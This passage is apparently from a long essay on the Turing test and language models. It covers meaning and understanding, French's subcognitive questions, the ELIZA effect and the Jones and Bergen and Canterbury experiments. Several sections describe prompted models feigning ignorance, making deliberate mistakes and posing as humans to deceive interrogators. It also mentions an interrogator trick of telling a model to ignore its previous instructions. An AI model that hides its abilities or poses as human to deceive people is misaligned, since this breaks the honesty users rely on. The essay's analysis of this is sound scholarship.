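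Another reply is that a model's words can refer to things even if the model has never perceived anything. We can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him because we belong to a community that has kept using his name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that models may inherit reference from us in the same way, and Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses Saul Kripke's theory of names to reach a similar conclusion. This is plausible, but reference of this kind requires very little understanding. Someone who overhears "Peano" on a bus and asks who he was has referred to him while understanding almost nothing about him.

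Much of the recent dispute is about whether a chatbot's sentences have meaning, which is a different question from whether the chatbot understands them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. They accept that people can still gain knowledge from the outputs. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reply that meaning is "a low bar" and that a sentence can clear it even if the system that produced it has no mental states.

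Stone and Stojnić's view fits better with how we treat other text. If a chatbot prints that a train leaves at 9.15 and it leaves at 9.40, we would naturally call the sentence false, and a meaningless sentence can't be false. But even if they are right that a chatbot's sentences have meaning, it doesn't follow that the chatbot understands them. A railway timetable is meaningful too, and the man in the Chinese Room produces meaningful Chinese sentences without understanding the language.

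*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and treats the model's understanding as secondary to how people attribute meaning to its words. That may be the right approach to studying how people use chatbots, but it doesn't help an examiner who gets meaningful answers from a student who has crammed and still wants to know whether the student understands them.

### Understanding without consciousness, and the reverse

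Searle later restated his conclusion to cover consciousness as well as intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought of Manhattan is about Manhattan. The 1980 argument doesn't directly support this change, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) argues that Searle failed to distinguish competence with meaning, which a machine could have, from conscious awareness of meaning. On this view, language models might genuinely understand without experiencing anything.

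Krzanowski (2025) argues in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* that being conscious would not be enough for a model to mean anything by its words, and illustrates this with a thought experiment about copying hieroglyphs. Searle's Chinese room supports him, since the man in the room is conscious but understands no Chinese. So evidence that a model was conscious would not settle whether it understood, and it is at least an open question whether a model that understood would have to be conscious.

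### What a better examiner could find out

Dismissing this question because a language model only predicts the next word is a common mistake, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the redescription fallacy. It treats a system's initial training goal as a full account of what the system can do, and it ignores later training for other goals. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, is more careful but makes a similar leap. She argues that a student who corrects a mistake grasps the principle behind it, whereas a model merely adjusts to statistical patterns. But a model might do both, just as a student might grasp a principle through changes in the connections between neurons.

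A better way to tell them apart is to see whether the correction carries over to new cases, and van Duijn and colleagues report some poor results for models on this. In research from 2025, models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, in ways that no human who could give the definition would. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason before answering do much better, though the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy.

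Failures like these are evidence against understanding, and an interrogator can find them by conversation alone. By the same reasoning, a model that avoided them through long and inventive questioning would provide evidence *for* understanding, unless Searle's claim about programs is true. Experts on language technology were already divided before ChatGPT existed. In a 2022 survey, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. (Whether the inside of a model can settle what its answers leave open is a separate question.)

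Many models are also no longer confined to text, as the octopus was. Some take in images and sound, and others act as agents that write programs, run them and see whether they fail. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has learnt something about "delete" from its own actions as well as from other people's sentences. That is a small part of what Harnad asked for. But the result mostly reaches the model as more text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers use it for further training. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested whether such actions change how a model represents the meanings of these words.

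## Does the game test likeness to humans instead of intelligence?

An interrogator in the imitation game has to decide only which witness is human, not whether a witness understands anything. Critics object to this on two grounds. The first is that the game tests for the wrong thing, because being intelligent is different from being like a human. The second is that human judgement is unreliable, so the game would be a poor test even if it tested for the right thing.

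### Seagulls and flight

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepted that anything able to pass the game would be intelligent, but he objected that only something with a human kind of intelligence could pass. He explained this objection with a parable.

Two philosophers live on a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. They try to define flight, but moving through the air isn't enough, since a tossed pebble does that, and neither is staying up, since clouds and balloons do. They have read Turing, so they give up on a definition and invent the Seagull Test. They follow a real seagull on one radar screen and a supposed flying machine on another, and run any experiment they like. If they can never tell the two apart, they certify that the machine flies; otherwise, they draw no conclusion.

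The Seagull Test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats, albatrosses and perhaps seagulls from other islands. French concluded that the philosophers' test was for Nordic seagull flight, just as Turing's was for human intelligence.

The philosophers in French's parable can answer that they only wanted a sufficient condition for flight. French argued that a sufficient condition is of little use if almost nothing except a seagull can meet it. The parable therefore counts against Turing's test only if a machine would have to be almost human to pass the imitation game, and French had a separate argument for that.

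### Is Flugly a good name for a teddy bear?

French's argument relies on what he called subcognitive questions, which probe associations that people have built up without noticing. The interrogator first polls people from the same culture as the human witness on these questions. She then asks both witnesses the same questions and identifies as human the one whose answers are closer to the poll's average.

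Some of French's questions involve rating made-up names. He thought "Flugblogs" a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, because it brings to mind "ugh", "thug", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" suggests "snugly" and "cuddly", so it would suit a child's teddy bear but not a glamorous film star. A machine can't look these names up, because they don't exist. Other questions use ordinary words, such as how good dry leaves are as hiding places or grand pianos as wheelbarrows.

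French thought such questions could even reveal what kind of body a witness has. Someone with eyes on their knees would have unusual associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways, and these would eventually show in their answers. If so, text hides the body less well than Turing hoped. French also argued that nobody could ban such questions without ruining the test, because intelligence involves drawing analogies and stretching categories, and any question that tests these abilities relies on the same associations.

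French's argument is weak where it assumes that a machine could acquire human associations only by living a human life. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to get them from a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. He counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "bear", "accountant" and "actress" on pages about teddy bears, films and glamour. The figures were 421 out of 508,833 pages for the bear, 4 out of 21,682 for the accountant and 1 out of 12,216 for the actress. The one page for the actress was about a milk advertisement and contained the word "Fluid". On a scale from 1 to 10, these counts gave Flugly a 10 as a name for a teddy bear, a 2 for an accountant in a comedy and a 1 for a film star, which is the order French expected.

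This evidence is weak, since two of the three ratings depend on a few pages and Turney checked his answers only with an informal survey. But he was right that people's writing contains many associations that French thought could come only from experience, and language models train on far more text than Turney could search.

Recent experiments on made-up words have had mixed results. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented words whose meanings people could partly guess. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, ran a test closer to French's. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which of two invented words was closer in meaning to a real Italian word. One question was whether *alcolismo* (alcoholism) is more like "enfi" or "mavinchi". The models agreed with individual Italians between 48.5% and 58.8% of the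 time, mostly no better than chance. Telling the models to answer as native speakers made no significant difference.

The Italians also disagreed with one another, so even a machine that always gave the more popular answer would have matched them only about 70% of the time. Still, over 50 such questions, a person would give the popular answer about 35 times and a guessing machine about 25 times. An interrogator who had polled people beforehand could usually have told these models from people, though the models are not recent.

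The results support French's prediction better than his explanation. A much simpler program called fastText, which represents a word by the short strings of letters in it, agreed with the Italians 66.3% of the time. The experiment favoured fastText, because researchers had chosen the words using its own measure of similarity. But fastText has no childhood experience to draw on either, since it learnt its associations from text. Chen and colleagues suspect that the models do badly partly because of how they divide words into chunks. GPT-4o splits the invented word "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which gives an Italian reader much of a clue.

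Associations with real words differ too. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) collected 21 models' associations with 293 abstract nouns and sorted them into four kinds, such as emotions and purely verbal associations. The models gave more verbal associations than people do and fewer about feelings. The best model's pattern across the words correlated only 0.37 with the human one, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did not reliably do better. But when models were asked to rate directly how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour and so on, the best one reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. So the models have much of the information but don't use it as people do when they answer freely.

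French was therefore right that a well-prepared interrogator can find differences that have little to do with how intelligent a witness is, although Turing's average interrogator would not bring poll results. He was probably wrong that only a human life can supply human associations. If so, his view that a pass would guarantee intelligence is also weaker. A pass would be excellent evidence of a mind like ours if only a machine that had lived much as we do could pass. But if a machine can get enough of our associations from text, the game is easier than French thought, and a pass is weaker evidence.

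### What a capable machine has to hide

The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, complained that the game rewards the wrong skills. Turing had already suggested that the machine make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Hayes and Ford pointed out that the machine would also have to hide every other inhuman talent and think constantly about the impression it was making. They wrote that the result would be "an artificial con artist". One program that won the Loebner Prize sometimes mistyped a word, then backspaced and corrected it at the speed of a human typist. Temtsin and colleagues report that, more recently, experimenters told GPT-4 to play someone "not very knowledgeable" and "pretty bad at math".

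A machine can become easier to identify as a machine by becoming more capable. If it learns to translate a page into Finnish in two seconds, it becomes more useful, but it also has to learn to hide this ability from an interrogator. Hiding an ability well takes some intelligence, since the machine must know how fast people work and what they tend to forget. But a machine that never learned to do this could be just as good at everything else.

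The game is even harder for an honest machine. The human witness is trying to help the interrogator, so, as Oppy and Dowe note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the question "Are you a machine?" would quickly expose a machine that refused to lie. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* lists this question among the strategies its interrogators used. Banning it would not help much, because asking where the witness went to school would also expose an honest machine.

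As with the chauvinism objection, the reply is that these cases show only that an intelligent machine can fail the game, which Turing granted. That is enough to defend the game as evidence, since a pass can still indicate intelligence even if many intelligent machines fail, provided unintelligent ones seldom pass. But it does not justify using the game to measure how intelligent a machine is.

### Feathers on an aeroplane

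Hayes and Ford objected mainly to the Turing test as a goal for AI research. A 1993 textbook had defined AI as the effort to build a system that could reliably pass the test. They thought this goal led the field to disown its successes. Cameras and photocopiers contained ideas from AI that nobody advertised as intelligent, and critics dismissed specialised programs as "idiot savants". Hayes and Ford said they looked forward to owning several such programs, for jobs like mowing the lawn and preparing their taxes.

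Hayes and Ford compared the game to early attempts at flight, and thought that disguising a machine's inhuman talents was like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Early inventors put beaks on their machines and tried to make wings that flapped, an idea that still appeared in a textbook on aeroplane design in 1911. Imitation made sense while nobody knew which features of a bird mattered, but progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds. The Wright brothers worked separately on lift, stability, control and the ratio of power to weight. Aeroplanes now fly at three times the speed of sound, though they can't land on a branch. Engineers discovered the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial wings, and nobody could recognise it in a gull's wing before that discovery.

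The history of AI since 1995 only partly fits this comparison. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, which is a kind of imitation, and they are useful for much more than conversation. Copying the human example worked better than Hayes and Ford expected. But they could fairly reply that developers copied human writing to make useful systems, not to fool interrogators. Typing errors and feigned ignorance are still as unnecessary as feathers on an aircraft. French later reached a similar view in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), where he recommended building computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

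The game is also a poor measure of degrees of intelligence. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* objects that it is all or nothing and does not indicate what a partial success would be. French made the same complaint, noting that intelligence increases by degrees from spiders to sparrows to dogs to people. Hayes and Ford added that a player who gives himself away in a tenth of his remarks will almost always lose. A machine could therefore cut its slips from half of its remarks to a tenth with hardly any change in its results.

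"All or nothing" is too strong, since a win rate can take any value from 0 to 100%. Proudfoot also suggests that experimenters could adjust the difficulty by choosing human witnesses of different ages or linguistic abilities, though she says nobody knows whether this would help researchers progress towards human-level AI. But either method measures only how closely a machine resembles some human being. Eugene Goostman's pose as a thirteen-year-old made the game easier, but the program's score did not show that it had the intelligence of a thirteen-year-old. A machine that scores lower than another may be less intelligent, or just worse at hiding what it can do.

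### The ELIZA effect

Critics of the game object that people see minds where there are none, as Weizenbaum's secretary seemed to with ELIZA. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define the ELIZA effect as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify.

People attribute minds to things that do much less than converse. Viewers of a well-known psychological animation described a few moving triangles and circles as chasing, fighting and escaping from one another. One proposed explanation is that evolution favoured people who saw agents too readily, because mistaking a bush for a predator does little harm but the opposite mistake can be fatal. Freire and colleagues think fluent language strengthens this tendency, because language has ordinarily come from people with thoughts to express.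 The tendency may persist even when people know they are talking to a computer.

If interrogators attribute a mind to anything fluent, a machine's success may reveal more about the interrogators than about the machine. Oppy and Dowe reply that fooling people who are off their guard is not the same as passing the test. The secretary was not testing ELIZA, whereas an interrogator knows that one of the witnesses is a machine. People also learn to recognise such programs. Hayes and Ford report that Loebner judges instantly identified many programs as soon as they resembled ELIZA.

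Proudfoot's better reply is that the three-player game controls for the interrogator's readiness to see a mind. That readiness helps the human witness as well as the machine, and the interrogator still has to choose between them.

Suppose an interrogator scores each witness on how human it seems. Based on the conversation alone, the human would score 12 and the machine 8, but the ELIZA effect adds 4 to each. If the interrogator meets only the machine and accepts anything above 10 as human, the machine passes with 12. If she meets both, she compares 16 with 12 and still picks the human. Excessive suspicion, which can make Turing's 1952 jury version harder for the machine, also cancels out when she compares the two. ELIZA loses most of its three-player games, so the effect alone is not enough to win.

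The control works only if the bias helps both witnesses equally. A machine can add slang, flattery and spelling mistakes to seem more human, while the human witness may not think to do the same. Hill, in *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, points out that nobody seems to have asked what instructions the human should get, such as whether to solve a puzzle or dismiss it as silly, and whether to refuse personal questions or just sulk. Turing wanted the human witness, B, to help the interrogator, but that leaves much undecided, and a human who sulks loses much of the benefit of the bias.

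Adding a second witness doesn't correct an interrogator's mistaken ideas about people. Some Loebner judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative and well-constructed paragraphs. The ELIZA effect can't explain that mistake, since it would have made her seem more human. The judges were wrong about how people write, and an interrogator with such a mistaken idea will favour whichever witness fits it.

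These ideas also change over time. Hayes and Ford note that Pascal's mechanical calculator astonished European academics because few people could do arithmetic, and that rapid mental calculation still counted as a sign of intellectual talent during the Second World War. As machines do more of what once seemed human, interrogators look for different signs. A machine that fooled one generation of interrogators could therefore fail with the next without becoming any less intelligent.

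## Do language models pass, and what makes them pass?

The best-known series of Turing tests was the Loebner Prize, which the inventor Hugh Loebner set up in 1991. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges at first questioned one witness at a time, on a single topic that the witness had chosen, and ranked the witnesses by how human they seemed. The best program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, and the prize for convincing half the judges was a silver medal and $25,000. The contest switched to three-player games in 2004 and was last held in 2019. In 2014, the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. This doesn't count as a pass, because the organisers took their pass mark from Turing's 70% forecast, which, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, was not part of his criterion.

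Researchers first tested language models in games with a single witness. In an online game called *Human or Not?*, more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either a person or a model playing a character. Players were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% when the partner was a machine (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, 2026). In 2024, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, found that interrogators in five-minute games judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time.

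The interrogators judged real people to be human 67% of the time, more often than the machine, so they could still tell the two apart to some extent. A score of 50% is also weak evidence of a pass in a game with one witness, because a trusting interrogator can call every witness human without having to choose between a person and a machine.

### Jones and Bergen's three-player games

Jones and Bergen then ran the three-player game. They first reported the results in March 2025 in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer game. The original experiments had 284 participants, of whom 126 were psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

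Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side and had up to five minutes to question both witnesses, in messages of at most 300 characters. The interrogator then chose the witness they judged to be human, rated their confidence and explained their choice. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that speed would not reveal which witness was the machine. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, and the typical game had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

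The main machine witnesses were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each tested with two prompts. The basic prompt said that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included recent news and details of the study that a real participant would know. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the combinations that worked best. For comparison, they included an older model, GPT-4o, with the basic prompt, and a version of ELIZA.

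The table gives the win rates.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the real person in 185 of its 254 games. Overall, LLaMa did about as well as the people it played against, though it did better on Prolific and slightly worse among undergraduates.

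It is harder to show that interrogators can't tell two witnesses apart than to show that they can, because a small experiment may miss a real difference. On Prolific, for example, GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 32 of 76 games, which is not significantly below 50%, so by the paper's test it was indistinguishable from a person there. But with so few games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 53%, and with the same prompt it clearly failed among undergraduates. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to deal with this problem. Interrogators in both groups picked the human over ELIZA well over half the time, so the experiment could at least detect a weak program. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt doesn't depend on this argument, because its win rate was significantly *above* 50% in both groups.

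Five minutes is not long to question two witnesses, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games that nobody could end early. They recruited 205 new participants from Prolific, who played 396 games. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead, with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was of borderline statistical significance.

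The longer game may have helped the interrogators a little. LLaMa's win rate on Prolific was 65% in the short games and 56% in the long ones, a drop that could be due to chance. In the short games, interrogators who spent longer on LLaMa were also more often right. But tripling the time did not bring either model's win rate below 50%.

### What the interrogators asked

Most of these interrogators made small talk, whereas Turing had imagined interrogators asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves. They asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and that figure includes questions about current events.

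Interrogators gave similar reasons for their verdicts. The most common, at 27%, concerned how the witness wrote, such as a typing error or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Another 23% concerned how the conversation flowed, and many interrogators just had a feeling.

Some of the less common approaches worked better. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as a string of nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for disrupting a language model, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. This may be because the methods work or because the people who thought of them were better interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. A model can describe being in love, for example, because people have written about it so often.

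Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it did not know something or had made a mistake were right more often than most. To pass, a machine in 2025 therefore had to hide what it knew, a requirement Hayes and Ford had complained about thirty years earlier. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing how much they knew.

These habits weaken a pass as evidence of thinking. Turing had in mind an oral exam in which a machine might have to defend a sonnet, and chatting for five minutes about someone's weekend plans takes much less ability. The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific workers and caught the machines more often. But they did better with almost every strategy, so their choice of questions alone can't explain their success. Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates could use knowledge shared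 by students at one university, such as the latest slang or the best places for lunch on campus.

Surprisingly, people who said they understood language models, or who used chatbots often, were not consistently better at the game in either group. Probably few of them were experts, though. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying interrogators for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback. Any of these changes could lower the models' win rates.

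### An experiment in which almost everyone caught the machine

Temtsin, Proudfoot, Kaber and Bartneck obtained almost the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They wanted to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible, so they set no time limit and ran the man-woman game as a baseline. After exclusions, 185 participants and 37 games of each kind remained. They barred computer science and philosophy students from the machine games because Turing had not wanted experts on the jury.

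The machine, GPT-4-Turbo, plainly failed. It fooled only one of 37 interrogators, while the men in the other game fooled 21 of 37, or 57%.

The two experiments differed in at least five ways.

| | Jones and Bergen, short games | Jones and Bergen, long games | Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B | GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Character in the prompt | Introverted young person who uses slang | The same | Student who writes formally but makes grammatical errors |
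| Time | Up to 5 minutes | Exactly 15 minutes | No limit; 14 minutes on average |
| Interrogators | Undergraduates and Prolific workers, four games each | Prolific workers, two games each | People at one university, one game each |
| Standard | 50% | 50% | How often men passed for women |
| Machine's win rate | 73% and 56% | 59% and 56% | 3% |

The choice of standard can't explain the gap between the two experiments' results. A win rate of 3% fails by any of the standards, and if we apply the men's 57% to the other experiment, GPT-4.5 still passes easily and the other models score within a few points of 57%, above or below. The comparison is rough because the interrogators were different people, but it doesn't suggest that Jones and Bergen's models passed only because their standard was easier to meet. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant difference between the men's score and chance,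 and suggest that later experimenters could use 50% and skip the second game.

Game length doesn't explain much either. Temtsin and colleagues argue that five minutes is too short, and have some evidence, since only 4 of their 74 games finished that quickly. But Jones and Bergen's longer games lasted slightly longer than the Canterbury average, and the models still passed. An interrogator with no time limit can keep going until satisfied, unlike one whose game stops at 15 minutes. Temtsin and colleagues found no relation between a game's length and whether the verdict was right, but with only one wrong verdict in the machine games, they could hardly have found one there.

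The interrogators probably mattered more. The Canterbury participants came to a laboratory, practised with a dummy chatbot and played a single game, so they may have taken it more seriously than someone earning money online for eight rounds. Jones and Bergen's interrogators chose ELIZA over a real person 23% of the time, which suggests that some of them were gullible or not paying attention. Others reasoned that ELIZA was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. People now expect a machine to be helpful and polite, so they can mistake a crude program that is neither for a person.

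GPT-4-Turbo had no such advantage, and the model and its prompt probably explain much of its low score. It was older than GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen note that interrogators in three-player tests had generally caught older language models more than 90% of the time. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o won only 17% of its games against undergraduates, so a low score for a model of that period is not surprising.

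The detailed Canterbury prompt instructed the model to play a student at the university, deny being a robot, change the subject fairly often and make frequent grammatical errors. It also instructed the model to seldom ask a question back, which was good advice, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators often judged a witness correctly when they went by how it handled questions. But the prompt called for formal language, which few students use in a chat with a stranger. It also called for pauses before answering, which a language model can't produce unless the surrounding software adds the delay, as Jones and Bergen's did.

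No one can say how much of the gap comes from the model, the prompt or the interrogators, because all three changed at once. To find out, someone would need to test models using Jones and Bergen's persona prompt with interrogators like those at Canterbury and no time limit. Until then, the two results are compatible, because GPT-4-Turbo failed with one prompt against careful interrogators, while later models passed with a different prompt against ordinary ones.

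*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* concludes that the original test can now be considered passed, but treats it as only one piece of evidence about whether chatbots are intelligent. This conclusion is fair if passing means that lay interrogators do no better than chance in a short game. Turing predicted in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to have any hope of passing with no questions barred, and 15 minutes of mostly small talk isn't enough to refute that prediction.

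### What the persona prompt contributed

GPT-4.5 won 73% of the time with the persona prompt and 36% with the basic one. Its parameters and knowledge were the same in both cases, so if its intelligence did not change, the extra wins must have come from something else.

With the basic prompt, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. GPT-4o won 21% of its games and ELIZA won 23%. Nobody thinks the two are equally intelligent, so the win rate was a very poor measure of intelligence in this comparison.

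The basic prompt told GPT-4.5 that this was a Turing test and that it had to convince the interrogator it was human. Its low score therefore can't be explained as a misunderstanding, like an able student's misreading of an exam question, with the high score taken to show what the model can do. GPT-4.5 did not work out that it should write briefly and casually, and stop sounding like a helpful assistant. Bergen told UC San Diego that models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

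Figuring that out itself takes a fair amount of intelligence. A person who had to pass for a member of another group would first ask how its members talk and what would give an outsider away. The experimenters did this part of the work for the model when they chose the persona from five candidates, so they deserve some of the credit for the pass.

Block similarly credited the look-up machine's puns to its programmers. But his programmers wrote every reply, while Jones and Bergen's persona prompt only describes a type of person. The model had to write its own replies, inventing the details of a life, keeping them consistent and answering whatever the interrogator typed.

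Jones and Bergen deny that the importance of the prompt undermines the pass. They argue that every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and that a model with no prompt would fail simply because it would say it was an AI. Developers could also train a model to act human without being told to. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) offers some support for this. Its model, trained to produce humanlike messages, won 57% of comparisons with real people's replies in chats and 50% on the discussion site Reddit, though the comparisons involved no interrogation.

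This is a good defence of the claim that the models passed, because Turing expected people to prepare the machine for its part and judged the result by the interrogators' verdicts. It is a weaker defence of the claim that passing shows a model thinks, because it leaves open how much of the thinking behind the pass was the experimenters' own.

#### Could it all be tricks?

In an earlier prompt, Jones and Bergen had the model play a young person who used slang and didn't take the game very seriously. Temtsin and colleagues noticed that this character closely resembled Eugene Goostman. Both characters lower the interrogator's expectations, because nobody is surprised when a thirteen-year-old doesn't know something or a bored teenager answers in three words.

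Jones and Bergen accept that style played a part but say that it "cannot be the whole story". In a three-player game, the machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other window, and it has to do so in half its games to reach 50%. They conclude that a model could not succeed through superficial tricks alone, though it might fail for superficial reasons.

They are right that tricks alone are not enough. A witness that used perfect slang but answered every question with another question would soon look odd next to a person, and ELIZA lost most of its games. But once both witnesses can hold a sensible conversation, tricks can still decide who wins. Suppose interrogators decide half their games on style and half on everything else, and the machine wins 56% of the second half whatever its prompt. If it wins 16% of the games decided on style with the basic prompt and 90% with the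 persona prompt, its overall win rate rises from 36% to 73%, as GPT-4.5's did. This breakdown is invented, but it shows that style could account for the whole improvement, even in a direct comparison with a person.

Some evidence suggests that the persona accounts for much of the models' success. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave newer AI systems transcripts of 557 of the five-minute games and asked them which witness was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 96% of the time when the machine had no persona and 59% when it had one. GPT-5.5 fell from 93% to 58%, and the original human interrogators from 69% to 40%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in word choice, was about as accurate with the persona as without it. The persona therefore hid the signs that a reader notices but left others that the detector could use.

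A direct test would be to give the human witnesses the same persona. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang. If they did, most of GPT-4.5's lead would be due to the persona. If GPT-4.5 still won 73% of its games, the persona would matter less than it appears to.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. In 1950, a lack of intelligence was what would most obviously give a machine away, so a test of humanlikeness was a reasonable test of intelligence. Computers have since become better than most people at arithmetic and chess, and interrogators now look for personality, humour and mistakes. A machine may still need a good deal of intelligence to pass, but more intelligence won't help if its manner gives it away.

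"Humanlikeness" also needs careful reading, because no machine can literally be more like a human than humans are. Jones and Bergen explain GPT-4.5's lead by saying that interrogators compare each witness with their own ideas of people and of AI. GPT-4.5 fit their idea of people better than many real people did, and didn't fit their idea of AI. That advantage could fade as interrogators learn that chatbots can write like slangy, bored teenagers.

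### A test in group chats

Di Maio and colleagues tested 17 people and 19 AI agents in an online "hotel". Participants joined rooms of four, chatted for three minutes under false names and then said who they thought was human. The AI agents answered the same question, so everyone was both interrogator and witness. Nobody knew how many of the four were human.

Di Maio and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it named all the humans and no machines, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight. People were correct 72% of the time and the AI agents 47%. Even so, only half of the participants people named as human were human.

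The agents ran on small models that anyone can download, with between 7 and about 20 billion parameters, so their failure is weak evidence about what the best models could do. People wrote about five words per message, while the machines wrote more than three times as many and sent far more messages. People also made about twice as many spelling mistakes. Qwen2.5-14B misspelled the most of the four models and was the hardest for people to identify, though a larger model was the easiest. With only four models and 17 people, the link between misspelling and being hard to identify could be a coincidence, but it fits Jones and Bergen's finding that interrogators attend closely to style.

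### Have newer models played?

GPT-5 is the newest model Jones and Bergen tested, but much newer ones exist. Researchers have used several of these in experiments related to the imitation game, but no one in those experiments questioned a new model and a hidden human side by side.

Mitropolsky and colleagues used nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had them imitate one another instead of people. Hager and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 only as judges. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people answers by GPT-5 beside human ones to find out whether interrogators fail because the texts are alike or because they miss the differences. But the participants could not ask follow-up questions.

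*MIMESIS* (2026), which tested how well models can stand in for human users of AI systems, is the closest thing to a trial of a more recent model. Claude Opus 5 got the highest rating in the comparison for matching people's writing style, 3.92 out of 5. Yet when a judge had to separate its conversations from real ones, the judge's accuracy was 42 percentage points away from chance, out of a possible 50. A small model trained to imitate users was slightly harder to tell from people, at 39 points.

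So a newer, more capable model is not necessarily better at passing for a person. GPT-5 did not beat GPT-4.5's win rate either, though its games were longer and it used a persona prompt that Jones and Bergen had chosen because it had worked well with earlier models. Today's best models could very likely pass a five-minute game with a prompt written for them. A more interesting question is whether they could pass with only the basic prompt, because they would then have to work out for themselves how to seem human.

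## If interrogators cannot tell machine from human, what has been measured?

Indistinguishability is a relation between two sources of text and an observer, not a property of the machine. One observer may easily tell apart texts that another cannot.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave readers 60 articles, half by journalists and half by GPT-4o. Four readers who seldom or never wrote with language models attributed 57% of GPT-4o's articles to a machine, but also 52% of the journalists' articles, so they did little better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. Five readers who often wrote with such models correctly identified 93% of GPT-4o's articles and misattributed about 4% of the journalists'. Across 300 articles, including some by newer models and some reworded to avoid detection, the majority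 vote of these five was wrong once.

Nine readers is a small sample, but the gap between the groups is hard to attribute to chance. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for frequent chatbot users, perhaps because a few lines of chat contain far fewer clues than an article.

### The best possible observer

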